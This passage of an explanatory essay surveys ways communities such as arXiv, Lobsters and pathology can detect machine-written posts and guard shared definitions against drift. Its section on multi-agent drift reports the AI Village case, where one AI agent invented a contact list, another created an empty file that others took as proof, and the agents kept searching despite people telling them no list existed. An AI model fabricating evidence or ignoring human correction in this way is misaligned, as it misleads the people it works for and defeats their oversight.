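If D is 0.9, the limit is 99.5%, which leaves room for a good detector. If models imitate people so well that D falls to 0.1, the limit is 59.5%, not much better than chance.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied that this limit applies to a single sample, and that detection gets easier with more text from the same source. Suppose a weak detector flags 60% of a model's posts and 40% of a person's. One flag is weak evidence, but if moderators run the detector on 100 independent posts from an account and classify it as a machine when more than half are flagged, they will be wrong only 2 or 3% of the time. The Zurich researchers' comments on r/changemyview also showed a pattern only when somebody collected all of them. This approach suits accounts with a long history but doesn't help with a stranger's first post, where moderators need help most.

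Even a perfect detector would estimate only who chose the words, not whether they were true. If someone took a false claim from a chatbot and retyped it in their own style, the detector would pass it. It would also flag a chemist's accurate report of an experiment if the chemist had asked a model to translate it.

### Proof of being a person

Identity checks examine the poster rather than the text. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them one. A website can then ask for proof of a valid credential. The website and the issuer should not be able to link a person's activity across sites, even if they cooperate.

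These two requirements seem to conflict, since a site has to recognise someone who comes back for a second account without knowing who they are. Cryptography offers a way around this. In one common design, the person's phone keeps a secret number and calculates

pseudonym = H(secret, site name)

where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one site and an unrelated one on every other. The phone also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a genuine credential without showing which one. If moderators ban the pseudonym, its owner can't return under a new name.

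Some identity checks now exist or are planned. World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises and gives each person one digital identity. EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge proofs to its Wallet app so that people could prove their age without revealing anything else. After the Zurich experiment came to light, Reddit's chief executive said that the site would work with outside services to confirm that users are human.

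A limit of one account per person would have made that experiment much harder, because the researchers would have needed 34 credentials. It would also make agreement harder to fake, since nine endorsements would require nine credentials. But people can lend or sell their credentials. If a credential rented for $50, a company that wanted a product's risks forgotten could get a dozen accounts in a field of a hundred people for $600. Governments that issue credentials could also invent as many people as they wanted. Zhanggong's officials would have passed any identity check, since they were real people posting on instruction.

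The credential's main weakness is that a verified human can still post machine text. It proves that a person opened the account, but not that they wrote or even read the account's posts. Adler and colleagues designed it to limit how many accounts one operator can run. On the flooded forum, it would stop one operator from sending all 1,000 bad posts through new accounts, but it would not stop 1,000 people from sending one each.

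SocArXiv uses a much weaker check. Its moderators look for a consistent human identity, for example through ORCID, which gives researchers a permanent number. Anyone with an email address can register, so having a number is little proof of identity by itself. It becomes useful once it is linked to a career that other people can vouch for, which newcomers don't have yet. Stronger checks also have drawbacks. Iris scans worry people who don't want a company to hold data about their bodies, and Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting such data there in 2024. A government wallet excludes people without papers, and a dissident may not trust any system the government runs.

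### Vouching

Communities can instead ask their members to vouch for newcomers. Until January 2026, first-time authors could post on arXiv if they had an email address from a recognised research institution. They now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mainly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish.

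An arXiv endorsement provides little assurance, because arXiv asks endorsers only to judge whether a person belongs in the field, not to check the paper for errors. A busy professor may therefore judge a stranger by the vocabulary and references in their email, which models now imitate well. Endorsement also doesn't stop established authors from posting machine text, since they can post without asking anyone.

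The change puts people without connections at a disadvantage. Hacker News user mindcrime supports it but finds it distressing how much harder it will be for independent researchers to get a first paper accepted. A field that keeps out too many of these researchers will also struggle to replace members who retire.

The programming forum Lobsters holds members responsible for the people they invite. Nobody can join without an invitation, and the site publishes a tree that shows who invited whom. If an impostor gets in and invites three others, and each new account invites three more for two more rounds, there are 40 accounts. Moderators who catch a few of them can follow the tree to the rest. This responsibility gives members a reason to invite carefully, but also to invite only their friends, so the community may hear even less from outside critics.

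### Penalties and quotas

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit LLM output they evidently haven't checked. Thomas Dietterich, then chair of its computer science section, based the ban on the existing rule that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them (FlowingData, 2026). The ban makes Benson-Tilsen's idea a condition of entry, so authors may use any tool but must testify to the result. Mathlib similarly requires contributors to understand and answer for their code.

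The political scientist Scott Gehlbach sees nothing new in this for conscientious authors, who should already verify every number and proof that a human co-author contributes. Many people evidently don't check their co-authors' work. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but CERN Courier (2026) reports an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, which can identify and punish the person at fault themselves.

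The penalty applies only when there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover remark from the chatbot. One of Dietterich's examples is a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. This high standard protects innocent authors much better than a detector's score would. But the penalty catches only careless people, because a dishonest author can run a second program that deletes such remarks and confirms that every reference exists. Raphael Wimmer's 54-second write-up of an imaginary experiment would need very little editing to avoid the penalty.

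The number of cases also makes a ban hard to enforce. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research integrity specialist Reese Richardson notes that thousands of papers with invented references reach arXiv every year. Staff would have to examine each case and hear appeals. If they punish only a few, authors have little reason to worry. Suppose that checking a paper's references takes a day, and that an author would give up 50 days of work to avoid a ban. The author is then better off skipping the check unless the chance of a ban is above 2%.

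Anna Abalkina, another specialist in the article, welcomes the ban because it mainly targets paper mills, which sell fake papers, and lets legitimate authors appeal. But the ban may miss a paper mill that can afford the second program and catch a student working alone who forgets to delete a line. It may also last longer than a year for people without a record. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that some authors will then have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before the restriction ends.

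Authors who don't write in English face an additional risk. Since February 2026 arXiv has required an English version of every paper. The deciding factor was the availability of free translation software, according to Physics Today (2026), and more than 45 people objected in comments on the announcement. Slator reports that arXiv accepts AI translations that are faithful to the original. But an author with little English can't easily tell whether a translation is faithful, and is still responsible for it. Such an author is also less likely than a native speaker to notice if the model has left a remark to its user in the English text.

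In October 2026 arXiv added a quota of two submissions a month per person. According to 闻 (2026), a Chinese news report, rejected papers count too because moderators have spent time on them. A quota requires no detector and no judgement about who wrote what. But it treats a careful author who uses AI to finish three good papers the same as someone who submits three bad ones, which is part of Avasthi's complaint. Beginners are also more likely than experienced authors to have their first two papers rejected on formalities and have to wait until the next month.

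Total submissions rose again in the quota's first month, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the quota. But if most of the growth comes from more people submitting papers, as Contaldi found in mathematics, limiting how many each person can submit can't do much to stop it.

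None of these checks would catch a change in the meaning of a word. An established researcher might run a real experiment, ask an AI assistant whether one test is enough to call the result "robust", and be told that it is. The researcher might then write the paper by hand, check every reference and sign it in good faith. The paper would pass any detector, identity check or endorsement rule, and the researcher would be ready to answer questions about it.

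## Methods for keeping shared meanings fixed

Anyone who asked that researcher which tests the result had passed would quickly learn that there was only one, but nothing in the paper prompts readers to ask. With methods that protect meanings, people ask such questions routinely and record the answers so they can compare them with later ones.

### Written definitions

The simplest method is to write a definition down, with a date and the name of whoever is responsible for it. LessWrong's page defining *Rationalist taboo*, a technique the forum's members use, has numbered versions and a history of ten edits between June 2009 and October 2020. For each edit, the history lists the editor's name and the number of characters added and removed, but six edits have no explanatory note. If someone changed "three tests" to "one test" in a definition of "robust", a history like this would show only a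 few characters added and removed, as it would for a corrected typo.

A register of definitions needs an owner who must approve and explain each change. It also helps to list the claims that depend on each definition. For example, suppose a community counts a finding as replicated once it passes three tests, and reports a 90% replication rate. If the register lists that rate under "replicated", anyone who lowers the requirement to one test will also have to recheck the rate, much as changing a definition in the proof assistant Lean can break old proofs.

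A register doesn't help people who never open it. *Using Progressive Muscle Relaxation to Increase Academic Engagement for Elementary School Students*, a study of autistic pupils, avoided this problem by printing the definition of "academic engagement" at the top of every data sheet. This was meant to limit observer drift, in which people who record behaviour gradually change what they count. A journal could likewise print the three tests beside the box where authors declare a result robust.

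The words in a definition can also shift in meaning. One of the three tests is whether a finding holds under a different statistical model, and an author could change a single minor setting and call the model different. A rule about how different the model must be would have the same problem, because the words in that rule can shift too. Eventually members have to rely on shared examples, as Kuhn's physics students do.

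### Doing without the word

In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends restating a claim without its troublesome term. In his example, Albert thinks a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry thinks it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says the tree causes acoustic vibrations, Barry says nobody has an auditory experience, and they find that they agree. LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* bars synonyms as well. A writer who couldn't call a result "robust", "reliable" or "solid" would have to write, for example, that it held under a second statistical model and that nobody had tried anything else.

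The technique can also expose false agreement, which matters more for redefinition. Yudkowsky guesses that if a group of futurists were asked whether artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using the term, they might disagree badly. People who agree have no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, as they might if they were arguing, so a changed meaning can go unnoticed for years.

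The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, describes a way to test whether a dispute is only about a word, called the method of elimination. Two people who disagree about a sentence stop using the suspect word. They then look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, they disagree about more than the word. If they can't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

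When people dispute what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered versions. Two researchers might agree that a finding is robust₁, having passed one test, but not robust₃. They can then ask how often robust₁ findings replicate.

Chalmers allows an exception for very basic concepts. If a language's only moral term were "good", people barred from using that word could not state their moral disagreements, even if those disagreements were real. So a word may still have meaning even when people can't explain it without using it.

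Many ordinary words also have no clear definition that could replace them. When an author uses such a word, a reader can ask about borderline cases, such as whether a result is still robust if it holds under a different model but vanishes when three extreme data points are removed. The case has to be one where the answer depends on whether the old or new meaning is used, because everyone will call a result robust if it passed all three tests. People can often answer such questions about words they can't define, as Johnny could with swans.

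Yudkowsky and Chalmers argue from examples, and neither tested whether the technique protects a group from redefinition. The technique also takes time, which the moderators of a flooded forum don't have.

### Reference cases

A community can put the same borderline questions to all its members at regular intervals. Competent members label a fixed set of examples once, and the community freezes those labels. Later members label the same examples without seeing the original answers. For "robust", the set might contain 100 short descriptions of results, half of which are robust by the three-test standard. Many of the rest should have passed one or two tests, since clear failures would show little about where members set the boundary.

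Raw agreement with the frozen labels can mislead, because people agree on some cases by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When labels are evenly split, guessing is right half the time. Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8, and agreement of 70% gives 0.4. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, which uses kappa to check people who code videos, treats values above 0.80 as strong and those above 0.40 as weak.

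Suppose members have dropped two of the three tests. They still accept the 50 results originally labeled "robust", but they also accept 30 of the others, so they match the frozen labels on only 70 cases. But two of these members differ from each other on just four cases. Each calls 80 results robust, so chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and their kappa is (0.96 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.88.

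| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Members and frozen labels, before the change | 90% | 0.80 |
| Members and frozen labels, after the change | 70% | 0.40 |
| Two members with each other, after the change | 96% | 0.88 |

A journal that checked only whether its referees agreed with one another would find no problem in the last row, because the referees have all drifted together. It could detect the change only by comparing their judgments with the frozen labels.

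Kappa doesn't show the direction of disagreements. Careless members who wrongly rejected 15 robust results and wrongly accepted 15 others would also score 0.4. In the example, all 30 disagreements go the same way. If each direction were equally likely, that would happen by chance about once in 500 million attempts. Counting the disagreements in each direction also reveals an attacker who raises a standard, such as the company whose forum accounts kept demanding one more test.

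Relabelling has to be done without the labellers knowing that they are being checked. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), observers recorded disruptive behaviour while two assessors checked their work. When the observers knew which assessor was checking them, they shifted their criteria towards that assessor's. Their agreement with both assessors was much lower when they didn't know anyone was checking. A journal could therefore mix old cases in with the new submissions it sends to referees.

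Some organisations have kept a standard steady for years. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* followed 315 practitioners who used a scale of children's everyday functioning. The average correlation between their total scores and the reference scores was 0.990 at first, 0.989 after a year, and 0.986 after three years among the 193 with usable data. However, a correlation stays the same if every rater adds ten points to every score, so it could miss a shift that all the raters shared.

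### What old biopsies revealed

Medicine has real reference cases because hospitals keep tissue samples for decades. Pathologists give prostate cancers a Gleason score by how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope, with higher scores for more dangerous patterns. The review *Low-risk prostate lesions* looked for evidence that the threshold for a score of 6 had drifted.

In a 2005 study, Peter Albertsen and colleagues had a specialist regrade biopsies that other pathologists had first examined in 1990–1992. Of 454 samples that had originally scored 6, the specialist gave 171 (38%) a higher score. Because the tissue was the same, the difference came from how the pathologists graded it.

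The difference between the specialist's grades and the original ones may not all be drift, since a specialist may read slides differently from an ordinary pathologist of any period. Having the same specialist regrade recent samples would help separate the two effects. If the specialist agrees with today's ordinary pathologists but not with those of 1990, the standard has probably changed. The review found only four studies of the question and judged two to be at high risk of bias.

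A shift like this has the same effect as the change in "robust". If the more worrying samples now score 7, patients with a 6 today have milder disease than patients with a 6 in 1990. A doctor who quotes the older patients' survival rates will make the outlook sound worse than it is.

### Alarms and archives

Relabelling takes people's time, so a field could do it for only a few of its terms. A program that tracks word vectors could monitor all of them and raise an alarm when the words that appear around a term change sharply. Most alarms would be false. If the program checks 2,000 terms a month and wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 20 false alarms. If one term a month really changes and the program has an 80% chance of catching it, about one alarm in 26 is real.

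New research topics would cause some false alarms, and noise like that in the MoltBook figures would cause others. The program would also miss cases where authors dropped a test but kept writing the same sentences, so it is more useful for suggesting which terms to relabel than for deciding whether a meaning has changed. For a term with countable criteria, such as "robust", a field could instead count the tests described in the methods section of each paper whose authors call their result robust.

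Any method a community uses requires old text to compare with the new. In 2024 Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a database of how often people use words, because AI-generated text had contaminated its sources. The programmer John Graham-Cumming runs a site that links to collections of text from before AI writing spread. The site is named after low-background steel, which contains less radioactive contamination because it was made before the first nuclear explosions.

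A community can detect changes to its archive by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the files. But members whose concept has switched, as Oscar's did, could still misread the unaltered text. Keeping the full methods sections and the frozen reference cases makes the archive more useful, because they show what authors did before they used the word.

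### Drift among AI agents

AI agents that share files and messages can lose a common meaning. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this shared-understanding drift. The agents' vocabulary, conventions and treatment of shared files gradually stop matching the facts, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has.

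One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In 2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found it took it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

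This was a false fact rather than a changed meaning, but Reid and colleagues think agents can also shift the working interpretation of an instruction as they adapt to one another. They propose four controls:

- Check facts, terms and standards periodically against a source outside the system.
- Mark which shared files agents have generated and which somebody has verified, and tell agents to give more weight to the verified ones.
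- Check the output of each stage against the original task.
- State the meaning of key terms in the instructions for the task.

A research group could apply the last control in a minute. If the assistant's instructions had included the three tests, it would probably not have told the researcher that one was enough. Reid and colleagues report no trials of the four controls together, and they don't call any of the measures that might have helped in the AI Village a clean fix. Outside checks also help only if agents accept the answer. Reid and colleagues note that current benchmarks measure how easily agents adopt a wrong belief, but not how firmly they then hold it.

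Another possible check is to ask several companies' models the same borderline question. If one model calls a one-test result robust and another doesn't, the user knows to look further. Agreement is less informative. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so comparing their answers would not reveal those errors. Models trained on a field's recent papers may also have learned the same changed meaning of a term. A model that finished training before the change could give a more independent answer, if it is good enough to understand the question.

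### Tools that trace claims

AI could also do checking that nobody has time for. In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* (December 2025), Oliver Sourbut and a co-author propose a "full epistemic stack". One layer would record where observations and documents come from. Another would link each claim to its evidence and to the arguments against it. A third would help readers decide what to trust, while letting them weigh the evidence in their own ways. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, Sourbut argues that AI helps here mainly because it can do large amounts of clerical work, not because it has deeper insights. He suspects that getting people to care about accuracy may be the larger part of the task.

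Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five related tools. One would trace any claim back through its citations to the original data. The others would add context to misleading pages, flag manipulative rhetoric, track how reliable public figures have been, and test AI systems for bias and flattery.

Parts of such a system already exist. AI systems write some of the context notes on X, which human users must approve, and there are early prototypes for tracking reliability. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to tracing claims, but warns that errors could accumulate when a language model works through a long chain. If the model gets each link right 95% of the time, it gets all of a ten-link chain right about 60% of the time. Checking could also be expensive. Forethought estimates that checking the rhetoric in an hour's reading could take 3 million tokens (the pieces of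 words that models process) and cost anywhere from one dollar to hundreds of dollars. Neither proposal includes results from a test of a complete system.

A tracing tool could also miss a redefinition. Suppose a study finds that robust results replicate 90% of the time, and counts a result as robust if it passes three tests. A new paper cites that finding but requires only one test. Forethought's proposed cite-checker, a button for asking whether a paper says what someone claims, would correctly confirm the citation. To find the problem, it would have to compare the two definitions. Forethought also wants a writing tool to flag "hedges that shift meaning", which is closer to what a field would need.

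A checker meant to catch an assistant's misused terms may have learned the same wrong meanings. Suppose the assistant misuses a term in 10% of papers and an independent checker catches 90% of these mistakes, so that 1% of papers still contain one. If the checker shares the assistant's misunderstanding in half of the 10%, it misses all of those mistakes. Even if it still catches 90% of the rest, 5.5% of papers will contain a mistake.

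*The Epistemic Suite* (Kelly, 2025) proposes diagnostic questions for AI output, including whether it ignores changes in a term's meaning over time. The method relies on the model to run the diagnostics. Kelly recognises the danger in this and treats a model's statement that it has run one as more output to examine, not as evidence. Kelly also doubts that a record of sources helps much if readers trust a fluent answer and don't open the record.

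A community could measure what a checker misses by planting errors, as the BMJ's editors did with their reviewers. For example, it could take 100 old papers, change how 20 of them use a key term, and count how many of the changes the checker finds.

### Tests against an attacker

Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods against a person or AI system deliberately trying to change a community's term. The evidence so far comes from accidental drift, related tasks or argument.

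| Method | Evidence so far | How an attacker might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition register | In everyday use | Keep the wording and loosen how people apply it |
| Taboo and borderline questions | Argued from examples | Rehearse the expected answers with an AI system |
| Reference cases | Used against accidental drift | Learn the published cases and misuse the term elsewhere |
| Word-vector alarms | Used in research on language change | Change practice but not the sentences |
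| Preserved archives | In use | Choose a term newer than the archive |
| Comparing several models | Overlap in errors measured | Plant text that all the models learn from |
| AI tools that trace claims | Prototypes of some parts | Exploit a fault that the checker shares |

Reference cases seem the strongest of these methods, because they test how members apply a word and can be hard to prepare for. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, a community could publish its method and keep some of the cases secret. It would need to replace the secret cases from time to time, since members who have labelled them may share them with an AI assistant.

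### Changes worth accepting

A frozen label records what a word used to mean, and the old meaning may have been worse. The Gleason system changed openly in 2005 and again in 2014. The 2005 rules moved fused glands from pattern 3 to pattern 4, which raises a patient's score. *Clinical Validation of the 2005 ISUP Gleason Grading System* tested the new definitions on tissue from 333 men whose operations went back as far as 1992.

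In *Race, tumor location, and disease progression among low-risk prostate cancer patients*, a pathologist who applied the 2014 rules moved 200 patients (36%) from a score of 6 to a higher one. That is almost the same share as in Albertsen's study of the old biopsies, so the size of a change doesn't show whether it was drift or reform. After the 2014 change, though, doctors could look up the new rules, and researchers could regrade old samples before comparing them with recent ones.

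The same approach would work for "robust". If one of the three tests turned out to be useless, the field should drop it openly by announcing the change, giving the definition a new version number, recalculating the replication rate, and adding a second set of labels to the reference cases while keeping the first. A field could even require a single test, provided that its members stopped quoting the old 90% figure.

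Some changes in how a word is used matter because they affect what people do. Chalmers notes that whether a community counts an act as "torture" can greatly affect attitudes towards it, even among people who agree on every detail of what happened. Such disputes are worth having even though they are about words. The review of prostate lesions was written for the debate over whether to stop calling the lowest-risk lesions "cancer". A gentler name might spare some men needless fear and treatment, but it might also lead others to skip their check-ups. Doctors who described the lesions without the word might find that they agree about the medical risk and disagree only about how patients will react to the name.
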